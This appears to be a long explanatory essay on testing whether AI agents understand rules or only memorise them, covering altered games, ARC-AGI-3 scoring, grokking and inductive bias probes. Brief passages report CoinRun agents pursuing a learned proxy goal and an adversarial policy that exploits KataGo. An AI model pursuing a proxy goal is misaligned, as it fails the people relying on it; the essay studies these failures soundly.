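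Agents that started with a correct program, whether their own or the true one, solved the related world in 15 of 42 attempts. Agents without one solved it in 5 of 64. In the control world, agents succeeded in 2 of 42 attempts with a correct program and 1 of 64 without. The most informative cases are the six in which an agent had discovered a correct program by itself. In these, agents solved the related world five times out of six when they started from that program and two times out of six when they started from nothing.

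The design is better than the data collected so far. The test used nine models but only four sets of worlds, so a mechanism that happened to be easy to reuse would count many times. The control worlds were also too hard. Agents solved them in only 3 of 106 attempts, too low a success rate to show whether a misleading program had hurt performance. A control world that fresh agents solve about half the time would show whether agents wrongly apply an old mechanism to a system that lacks it. Because each new copy received the lesson as a written program, the test measures how well an agent can use a correct description, not whether it would have remembered and reapplied the idea unprompted.

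One failure shows why agents have to be scored under unfamiliar conditions. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of two competing populations and cut the model's error on the experiments it had run by 76%. On the hidden tests, where an error below 0.1 counts as a pass, the model's error rose from 0.29 to 126. The new equation made one population grow without limit whenever it started high enough, which had not happened in any of the experiments used to fit the equation.

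### Altered games

To test an agent that stores its skill in its weights, evaluators usually train it on a game, stop the training, and then change the game, because they can't simply give the agent a different lesson.

In the game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Kansky and colleagues, in *Schema Networks* (2017), trained a standard agent on the game and then tested it with small changes, such as raising the paddle slightly or putting an obstacle in the middle of the screen. A person would barely notice the higher paddle, but the agent's score fell sharply. Their own system, which learned rules about how objects affect each other, coped much better. However, it had an advantage because it was given a list of the objects and did not have to find them in the image.

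In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still jumped the obstacles skilfully, but they often ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. They had kept the skill of getting through a level without learning to seek the coin itself, because "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training. Putting the coin in random places in even a small share of the training levels made the mistake much rarer.

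Delfosse and colleagues made old Atari games easier in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), to answer the objection that any altered game is harder because it is unfamiliar. People do at least as well on the simplified games, but the agents' scores dropped sharply. In normal Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can place its own paddle by watching the opponent. In one simplified version, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball, so that shortcut fails even though the ball is as easy to see as before.

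Even an agent that plays better than any person can have such gaps. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it was not a good Go player in general. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, a threat that KataGo did not detect until too late. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and beat Go programs with it unaided. The rules of Go had not changed, but KataGo had learned by playing against itself and had rarely met such positions.

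Repairs have worked only partly. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested three: training on positions that contained the trick, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the original attack, but none withstood new attackers trained to beat the repaired program. An evaluator who retests a repaired agent only on the old failures may conclude that it has learned the general principle when it has learned only those cases.

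Language-model agents show a similar pattern when they learn to use software tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model in two ways, by having it imitate correct sequences of tool calls and by rewarding it for correct answers. Then they changed the tools. For instance, a tool that used to multiply by 0.5 now multiplied by 0.1, as its description stated. The imitation-trained agent more often kept using the old number. It also tended to call a tool with a familiar name even when the description now forbade it. The reward-trained agent handled both changes better. But when they reversed the order in which two tools had to run, both agents did much worse and often acted as if the old order still applied.

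Lv and colleagues then rebuilt the imitation training so that 30% of the examples contained reworded tools, unexpected errors or impossible requests. When a tool's description contradicted its name, the agent's accuracy was now 4.1 points below its level on unaltered tasks, compared with 50.4 points before the change. When the tool order was reversed, the gap shrank from 28.0 points to 9.8. The second result is more interesting because none of the added examples was designed to reverse the order of tools. The study covers a single seven-billion-parameter model released in 2024, so it is better evidence about these training methods than about leading agents.

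### Altered arithmetic, then and now

Two studies of earlier language models still shape the debate. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned school mathematics problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Scores varied between versions and tended to fall when the numbers changed, though only slightly for the best models of the time. Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more, by as much as 65%. In a problem about counting kiwis, for example, the researchers added that five of them were smaller than average, and some models subtracted five.

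In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2024), Wu and colleagues changed the rules of familiar tasks. They asked models to add in base 9, where the digits stop at 8, and to work with a chessboard on which the knights and bishops had swapped places. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers almost perfectly in base 10 and much less reliably in base 9, but it did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks. Together, these results suggest that it used a partly general method and also relied a good deal on recall. The researchers included simple questions to check that the model had taken in each change, which many later tests don't do.

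Those scores come from models that are now two or three years old. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost always right in the 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues, some of which changed a detail in a familiar question. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 82% of ICLWorld's computer tasks, even though ICLWorld's rules are deliberately odd. Recent models do sometimes answer the familiar version of a question, as the altered riddles showed, but the 2024 figures don't describe how they perform now.

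### When the new task is simply harder

A lower score after a change may mean only that the changed task is harder. People who understand addition also find it harder in base 9 than in base 10.

In The Imitator Game, Zhou and colleagues graded their tests by how far the robot's scene differed from the video. At the third of four levels, the robot gets a different object of the same kind, such as loose tea instead of a tea bag. At the fourth, it gets an object that it must use differently, such as matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep. On real robots, after some practice with each task, average success across the four levels was 42%, 42%, 39% and 29%, as one would expect if changing the method is hardest. But in simulation, success on the trained tasks was 62%, 57%, 48% and 63%, so the third level appeared to be the hardest. Two programs that had practised every task succeeded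 at cutting fruit and opening a box in none of ten trials at the third level and in all ten at the fourth.

This happened because of how the researchers had built the test. At the third level in simulation, they had also switched which arm the robot had to use. At the fourth, they had few simulated objects to choose from, and the robot could often handle the substitute much as it had handled the original. Anyone who read the levels as a scale of understanding would have drawn the wrong conclusion from the results at both levels.

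ICLWorld's robot tasks raise the same difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 35.7% of the 14 replays taught by video and on 11.8% of the 17 tasks with a different robot arm, table and friction. Those changes make it harder to grip and place things, whatever the rule is, and the models had usually picked out the right rule when asked. The two sets of tasks were also small and not identical.

Evaluators can deal with this by making the altered task easier, as Delfosse and colleagues did, or by stating the rule in words and seeing whether the score recovers. For an agent trained by reward, they can also train a second agent directly on the altered game. If the second agent does well and the first doesn't, the game is not too hard to learn, and the first agent's failure comes from what it learned before.

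People are also worse at transfer than designers of this kind of test tend to assume. In *Analogical Problem Solving* (1980), Gick and Holyoak asked students how to destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some of the students had just read about a general who split up his army and attacked a fortress along several roads at once. Most of these students missed the connection until the experimenters hinted that the story might help, and then most solved the problem.

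Those students had understood the story well enough to use it, but nothing had prompted them to. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, they had the depth but lacked the hold. An evaluator can use the same hint to test an agent. After a failed transfer, the evaluator tells the agent that the earlier lesson applies, without restating the rule, and runs the task again. If the agent now succeeds, it had learned the rule but had not recognised where to use it. If it still fails, but succeeds when the rule is spelled out, it probably never learned the rule from the lesson.

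## Watching the agent learn: speed, sudden gains and extrapolation

Most of the tests so far score an agent after it has learned, but how it learned is also evidence of whether it understands. An office agent that files invoices correctly after two corrections has probably inferred the $500 rule, while one that needs two hundred may have memorized the answer for each supplier.

### The efficiency of acquiring a skill

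In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argued that skill at a task reveals little about intelligence, because developers can buy almost any amount of it with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skill, given what it knew at the start and what it experienced along the way. For a single task, the idea is roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

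Priors are the relevant information the system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives. Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been perfect in training. The full formula averages over a chosen set of tasks T:

I = Avg_T [ ω_T · θ_T · Σ_C P_C · GD / (P + E) ]

Here θ_T is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω_T is the value we place on reaching it. C is a possible course of training that gets the system to that level, and P_C is the probability of that course. Courses that fail add nothing to the score, so a system that learns the task only sometimes scores lower.

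Chollet defines the other quantities by the length of computer programs. H(s) is the length of the shortest program that produces s, and H(s | t) is the length when the program gets t for free. If S is the shortest program that solves the task, then

GD = H(S | shortest perfect training solution, initial system) / H(S)

P = [H(S) − H(S | initial system)] / H(S)

E is the sum of how much the data from each training step could shorten the program still needed to produce S, divided by H(S). Suppose H(S) is 1,000 bits and two systems each start with 200 bits of the information needed to produce S. One solves the task after receiving 300 bits of relevant new information, the other after 800. Their values of P + E are 0.5 and 1, so if everything else is equal, the first system scores twice as high. A fast learner isn't penalized for seeing examples that contain nothing new to it, because they add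 nothing to E.

Chollet gives a small example of generalisation difficulty. A system has seen that −0.75 is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The shortest rule that fits is "yes if above zero". If −0.1 turns out to be a "yes", that rule fails, while a program that stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one gets it right. So the simplest summary of past cases isn't always the best preparation for new ones, and stored examples can sometimes generalise.

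No general method can calculate H, so nobody can compute this score for a real system. Chollet meant the formula as a guide to designing tests and didn't claim it was the one true definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

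Fast learning is also only indirect evidence of understanding. An agent may learn a new task quickly because the task closely resembles an old one. The formula accounts for this by including priors in the denominator, but priors are very hard to measure for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar games, applies part of this idea. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organisation's technical paper, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The agent is prompted to win but isn't told how, so it has to discover both the controls and the goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players need only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and other agents.

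Of the 135 games, 110 are private. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player should have learned. On the first level of one game, random play wins once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers tried to keep random success below one in 10,000.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people took on their first encounter with the game. Thinking and tool calls don't count as actions. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the agent's count,

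level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

The equation in the technical paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow a score of 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give the maximum as 1.15.

Suppose four people complete a level in 22, 30, 40 and 65 actions. The baseline is the upper median, which is the third of the four, so *h* is 40. An agent that takes 50 actions scores (40/50)², or 64%. One that takes 80 scores 25%. One that takes 35 would score 131%, which the cap reduces to 115%. ARC Prize stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, when it could score at most 4%.

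Later levels count for more, because each level's weight is its number. In a six-level game, the weights add up to 21. Suppose an agent matches the baseline on levels 1 to 3, takes twice as many actions on levels 4 and 5, and never finishes level 6. Its game score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5) / 21, or 39%, although it completed five of the six levels. A game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 15/21, or 71%. The total score is the average over all games.

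The baseline was originally the second-best player. According to the *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026), ARC Prize switched to the median on 14 April because it had found that a lucky early choice could decide who set the standard on a level. It estimates that this change and the higher cap together raised scores by about half a point.

### From under 1% to above the human baseline

At the launch in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best with 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.40%, GPT-5.4 with 0.20% and Grok-4.20 with 0.10%. Two newer models, GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%), also scored lower than Claude Opus 4.6.

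GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, and in July ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with preserved reasoning. ARC Prize reported that, with preserved reasoning and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

Several models have since joined it near the top. Besides GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 Argon, ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list omits the harness, but the figures for GPT-6.2 and Argon match their scores with preserved reasoning. Smaller models released in the same months are still far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%, although it solved 89% of the static puzzles in ARC-AGI-1.

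The forum commenter momom2 objected in *momom2's Shortform* that the scoring was designed to give people high marks, punish anything slower and hide anything faster. This is partly right. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, but this means only that at least two of the ten or so people who tried each game finished it. According to the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people finished 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games, which are the easier ones. The baseline for each level also leaves out everyone who didn't complete that level. So a typical person would score well below 100%, and comparing "100%" for people with "under 1%" for models exaggerated the gap.

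But harsh scoring can't explain the March results. A model that completed every level just inside the action limit would have scored about 4%, so models below 1% must have been failing most levels outright. The objection that the score hides superhuman play matters more now, because a score capped at 100% doesn't show GPT-6 Astra's 51.7% saving in actions. Evaluators comparing the best models need the action counts.

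The larger gap is that the score counts an agent's experience within the game but ignores its priors, meaning what it knew beforehand. ARC Prize suspects that developers' training data had covered its earlier puzzles, whether on purpose or not. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number-to-colour code while solving one of them, though nobody had given it that code. A developer could also generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them. Private games with new mechanics stop a model from replaying known solutions, but it could still benefit from that practice. GPT-6 Astra's result is therefore weaker evidence of how fast it would learn in a setting very unlike these games.

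ARC Prize concludes that GPT-6 Astra has passed human efficiency on this measure and that this is meaningful progress towards generalisation, but it doesn't claim that the model has general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, and ARC Prize notes that the real world is more complex and open-ended.

### What went wrong in 160 replays

A score doesn't show why an agent failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays together with the models' reasoning. ARC Prize staff wrote out a correct strategy for each game, coding agents compared the models' reasoning with that strategy, and a person checked the findings.

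In the most common error, the agent made a correct local observation but formed a false general theory, or none. In one game, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never combined the two actions, and it scored zero.

The models also mistook new games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout and wasted its actions testing that idea.

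Other runs show that a single success can be weak evidence of understanding. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character, a mistake that didn't matter on that level. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on targets and never recovered. An evaluator can catch this kind of mistake by asking the agent to predict the next screen before each action, because an agent with the wrong theory should make wrong predictions even while it is winning.

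The two models failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but failed to commit to it. In a game about reflections, GPT-5.5 noticed the mirror effect but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, its problem there was mostly with hold. The standard runs didn't return GPT-5.5's reasoning, so this evidence comes from a special mode that asked for more explanation, and its reasoning may have been somewhat different in the scored runs.

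ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, while brute-force methods remain wasteful. It had expected even successful models to need many more actions than people. In a 2025 preview contest, two programs that mostly searched for winning combinations took first and second place, with scores of 12.58% and 6.71%. So a modest score doesn't require much understanding, but human-level efficiency across many levels is hard to reach by search. GPT-6 Astra's notes from one game support this reading, as they list which control changed which mechanism and the order in which to lengthen and shorten them.

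### Köhler's apes

Psychologists have argued about whether sudden success after repeated failure shows understanding ever since Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees on Tenerife during the First World War. Some of his apes stacked boxes to reach hanging bananas. In *The Mentality of Apes*, he describes how a chimpanzee called Sultan tried for more than an hour to reach a banana outside his cage with two sticks, each too short, and gave up. Later, while playing with the sticks, Sultan happened to hold them end to end, pushed the thinner one into the hollow end of the other, and at once ran to the bars to pull in the banana. Köhler thought such apes had grasped how the parts of the problem fitted together.

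Critics replied that he didn't know what his apes had practised before, since most of them had grown up in the wild. In 1945, Herbert Birch gave six young chimpanzees raised in captivity the simpler problem of raking in food with a stick. Most of them failed. He then left sticks in their enclosure for three days, and the chimpanzees used them to poke and pry at things but never to rake in food. When he repeated the test, they all solved it quickly.

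In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues went further by teaching pigeons to push a box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb on a box and peck at a toy banana. When the banana hung out of reach and the box stood elsewhere, the birds at first looked back and forth between them. Then they pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked it. Birds that had missed part of the training failed to solve the problem.

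These experiments show that a sudden solution can depend on earlier practice, but they don't settle whether it involves understanding. Birch's apes had never practised raking in food, so they still had to use what they knew about sticks for a new purpose. After a sudden success, an evaluator should find out which parts of the solution the agent had already learned and test whether it can combine them in other ways. An AI agent's training records may show what it had already learned, but outside evaluators seldom have them.

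### Plotting each run separately

Averaging scores across copies of an agent can hide sudden gains. Suppose five copies of an office agent file invoices in batches and see the correct folders after each batch. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each copy gets nothing right until it discovers the filing rule and everything right afterwards.

| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Batch 4 | Batch 5 | Batch 6 |
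|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy B | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy D | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Copy E | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

The average rises by 20 points per batch, although no copy improves gradually. *The learning curve* (Gallistel, Fairhurst and Balsam, 2004) reports the same effect in animals. The group averages rose smoothly, but most individual animals improved abruptly.

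The remedy is to plot each run separately and then line the runs up at the point where each one improved. However, lining them up at the first success can make chance look like sudden learning, because every run will show only failures before that point, even if the agent is tossing a coin. The evidence comes from the trials after the first success, where an agent that has found the rule should keep succeeding on new cases, while a coin-tosser will succeed about half the time.

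All-or-nothing scoring can also make gradual learning look sudden. If a task takes ten steps and the agent's accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 60%. Plotting the number of correct steps as well as the final result shows whether the improvement was really sudden.

### Grokking

Some neural networks do improve suddenly, long after they seem to have finished learning, as one did when it was left training over a vacation. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI named this "grokking" in a 2022 paper. In one case, a network learning division in a number system that wraps around like a clock was nearly perfect on its training examples within a thousand training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on examples it hadn't seen.

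In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out what was happening inside a small network that learned to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of all possible pairs, and it too memorised first and generalised much later.

By then the network was treating numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding meant rotating. It represented a number *a* by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2πk/113 for a whole number k, and combined two numbers using identities such as

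cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

It then gave each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when *c* is correct. It did this for five values of k and added the results.

Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could measure how far it had developed in copies of the network saved during training. One measure was the network's error when they removed everything except the five circular components. Another was its error on the training examples when they removed only those components. The first began to fall, and the second to rise, thousands of training rounds before the network improved on unseen pairs. So the general method had been developing gradually while the network's memorised answers still dominated. The visible jump came when training removed the memorised part because of a built-in penalty on large weights.

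During that middle period, the network had part of a sound mechanism but still failed nearly every unseen case, so its behaviour alone would have suggested pure memorisation. An evaluator who can save copies of an agent during training should run transfer tests on each one and hesitate to treat an early failure as permanent. The internal measures are harder to apply elsewhere, because Nanda and colleagues could define them only after finding the mechanism. Grokking is also clearest in small networks trained repeatedly on limited data, so we may learn little from it about how large language models acquire most of their abilities.

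### "Wait, let's reconsider"

Language models sometimes write "wait" partway through an answer, abandon one approach and try another, which looks like insight. To find out whether these changes of approach help, d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained three small models on mathematics problems, cryptic crossword clues and the sliding-vehicle puzzle Rush Hour, and collected more than a million of their answers. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained a real change of strategy, and its judgements on the mathematics problems mostly agreed with people's.

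Only about 6% of the answers contained such a change. For the smallest model, answers with a change were right 2.6% of the time, and answers without one 16.4% of the time. This comparison is misleading because about 83% of the changes came from Rush Hour, which that model almost never solved. In mathematics, answers were right 14.4% of the time with a change and 32.7% without. For crossword clues, answers with a change were right more often, at 20.1% against 9.6%.

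Hard problems may also cause both changes of strategy and wrong answers. When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro allowed for differences between problems, the gap in mathematics shrank to about 8 points, and the advantage in crosswords was small enough to be due to chance. A change of strategy in these models therefore seems to be mostly a sign that the problem is hard. Prompting them to reconsider worked better. The smallest model's accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6% when the researchers reran it with an added instruction to think again.

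The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than leading models, so these rates may not apply to current agents. The method could also miss changes of strategy that don't appear in a model's visible reasoning. *AhaPro* (2026), a newer test built on rebus puzzles, also relies on visible reasoning to find these changes, though it acknowledges evidence that some reflective steps don't contribute to the answer.

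A more direct check is to have the agent continue its reasoning twenty times from just before the "wait" passage and twenty times from just after it. If it succeeds equally often from both points, the passage made no difference. If it succeeds much more often from the second point, something in the passage helped, and the evaluator can look at what changed.

### What does it learn from a little new data?

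People who understand a subject can learn a lot from a few new facts. Someone who knows chess needs only a few examples to learn a new label for certain positions, because they already see the board in terms of pieces and squares. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used this idea to design a test called the inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when the data fit many. The test retrains copies of a model on small amounts of new data to see which rules they use to extrapolate.

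One of their examples has five squares in a row. A counter starts on square 1, and the model sees only a sequence of moves, each of which is left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both leave the counter on square 2. In the researchers' terms, the two sequences lead to the same state. They first trained networks to predict the next legal move, which the networks learned perfectly. Then they ran the probe:

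1. Give each square a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 sequences, attach the label of the square where each one ends, and retrain a copy of the network to predict the label.
3. Ask that copy for the labels of sequences it hasn't seen.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from a fresh copy each time.

Random labels mean there is no fact about the labels for the network to know beforehand. It can only show how it groups the sequences. The probe gives two measures, in which *x* and *x′* are sequences:

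respecting state = P(same prediction for x and x′ | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction for x and x′ | different states)

A network that always answers 1 respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish states at all, so the evaluator needs both measures. Vafa and colleagues rescaled them so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect. On the five squares, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

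They also tried the board game Othello, where different orders of play can lead to the same board. The transformer almost always predicted legal moves, yet it scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer that had never seen the game. It was especially likely to confuse different boards that allowed the same next moves. Training it to predict legal moves had apparently taught it little about the board beyond what that task required.

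An evaluator can use a version of this test without retraining anything. Suppose the office agent must learn which invoices need a director's signature, and gets four examples that all fit both "over $500" and "from Acme". If it has been representing invoices in terms of their amounts, it should use the amount to decide which other invoices need a signature.

### Planets and a nonsensical law of force

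The best-known use of the probe concerns planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained those orbits by a force that also explains many other phenomena. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's force.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, each given as a list of positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit), so it clearly hadn't memorised the orbits.

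Under Newton's laws, the state of a solar system consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers then probed the network by retraining it on simple quantities calculated from this state. The retrained network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

They also retrained it to predict the force on each planet, which should obey

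F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The predictions were poor. To see what law they implied, the researchers used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems it returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which neither distance nor the sun's mass plays any part. Four other samples gave four other formulas, all of them nonsense.

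In a control, the researchers gave a simple method the true masses and positions and the same force data. The formula search then recovered Newton's law for all five samples, which shows that the task was possible. So the network could accurately predict paths in solar systems that were not in its training data, even though it had not learned the force behind them in any usable form.

### Was it the network or the way it was trained?

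In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the training set-up. Each coordinate had been divided into 7,000 bins, and the original network received a separate symbol for each bin instead of an ordinary number. It therefore had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, so it couldn't work out distances, let alone forces.

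The follow-up team gave the network positions as numbers and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They then varied how many past positions the network received. To find out what it had learned, they used linear probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity.

| Past positions visible | How well probes could read the force (R²) | How well probes could read the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
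|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

A network given a long history of the planet's positions could fit an ellipse and follow it. Two positions were too few for that, so a network given only two had to compute the planet's acceleration. The ellipse-fitting network predicted paths better because its method was less sensitive to noise, so choosing a network by its predictions would have favored the one further from Newton's law.

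This weakens any claim that transformers can't learn such laws, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues simplified the problem by keeping the sun's pull the same throughout, so their network never had to learn how force depends on mass. They also didn't repeat the retraining test. A probe can find information that a network holds but doesn't use on new tasks, and the inductive bias probe measures use on new tasks.

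A network may fail a retraining test because of how it was retrained. The original team varied the amount of retraining and the number of examples for Othello, and tried a simpler version of the orbit problem with only two bodies, but the results remained poor. They also acknowledge that an evaluator has to decide in advance which rule to look for. A network that fits ellipses would fail a test for Newton's law, even though an ellipse is a real rule that covers new solar systems. Its failure to predict forces wouldn't refute the claim that it understands the shape of orbits.

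The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the other moments. Most of the results were poor. But the prompt called the force values "outcomes" and never mentioned force, and all three models could have stated Newton's law if asked. They may simply not have recognised that it applied. An evaluator could check this by adding a hint that the outcomes are forces.

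## Comparing what the agent can explain, recognise and do

An evaluator has to test whether an AI agent can explain a rule, recognise cases of it and apply it, using the same rule each time. A student who can explain a rule can usually do the other two as well, so a teacher need not test all three, but an evaluator can't assume this of an AI agent. For example, the three language models that predicted planetary forces badly could almost certainly have recited Newton's law.

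For the office agent, that means asking it to state the filing rule, to pick out the misfiled invoices in a filed pile, and to file a new pile. Each test should use a fresh copy of the agent that has watched the same demonstration. Otherwise the agent may file correctly only because its own explanation is still in its context.

### Keystone sets

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) explain why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who believes a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get haikus wrong in the same way every time. A few well-chosen questions are enough to expose such mistakes.

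A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that only a person who has the concept would get all right. Suppose new clerks only ever take the filing rule in one of three ways:

| How the clerk takes the rule | $500 invoice from Birch | $800 invoice from Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Review anything over $500 (correct) | Paid | Review |
| Review anything of $500 or more | Review | Review |
| Review anything from Acme | Paid | Paid |

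Only a clerk with the correct rule answers "Paid" and then "Review". Neither question would be enough alone, so the two invoices are a keystone set.

In symbols, let X be everything relevant to a concept, such as possible examples of it. An interpretation f labels each item in X as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually have. Then S, a subset of X, is a keystone set if no smaller part of it would do and

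if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in F_h. An agent might have learned a rule that no clerk would think of, such as "review anything over $500 if it is a whole number of dollars". The agent would pass both questions but misfile an invoice for $812.40. Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding when an agent's f matches f* on all of S but differs elsewhere.

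So an exam written for people is a valid test of machines if machines misunderstand things in the same ways, or F_l = F_h, where F_l is the set of interpretations that language models can have. (Strictly, it is enough for every machine misunderstanding to be one that people also have.)

The argument is sound but hard to apply, because nobody has listed the members of F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as their keystones because we trust that someone who can define a haiku clearly knows what one is. Critics reply that students often memorise definitions they can't use. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that can define a concept but not apply it resembles those students. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this with another analysis that also required up to four correct classifications. Models that met this stricter standard did only modestly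 better on further questions.

### Right definitions, wrong examples

Their study tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a verse by pairing "out" with "soft". Asked separately, it correctly said that those words don't rhyme.

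| Task | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify: decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate: produce an example that meets set conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit: change something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first row differs because random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right on average. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on this task so that 1 would mean chance. Halving their figure of 0.55 gives the actual error rate of 27.5%, so the models were right 72.5% of the time.

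Critics say that doubling the first figure to correct for guessing inflates the results. The correction is reasonable, but the study's table describes its figures as percentages of questions answered incorrectly, so a reader could easily conclude that models misclassified most examples. Some critics halved all three figures, which is also a mistake, because the researchers doubled only the first.

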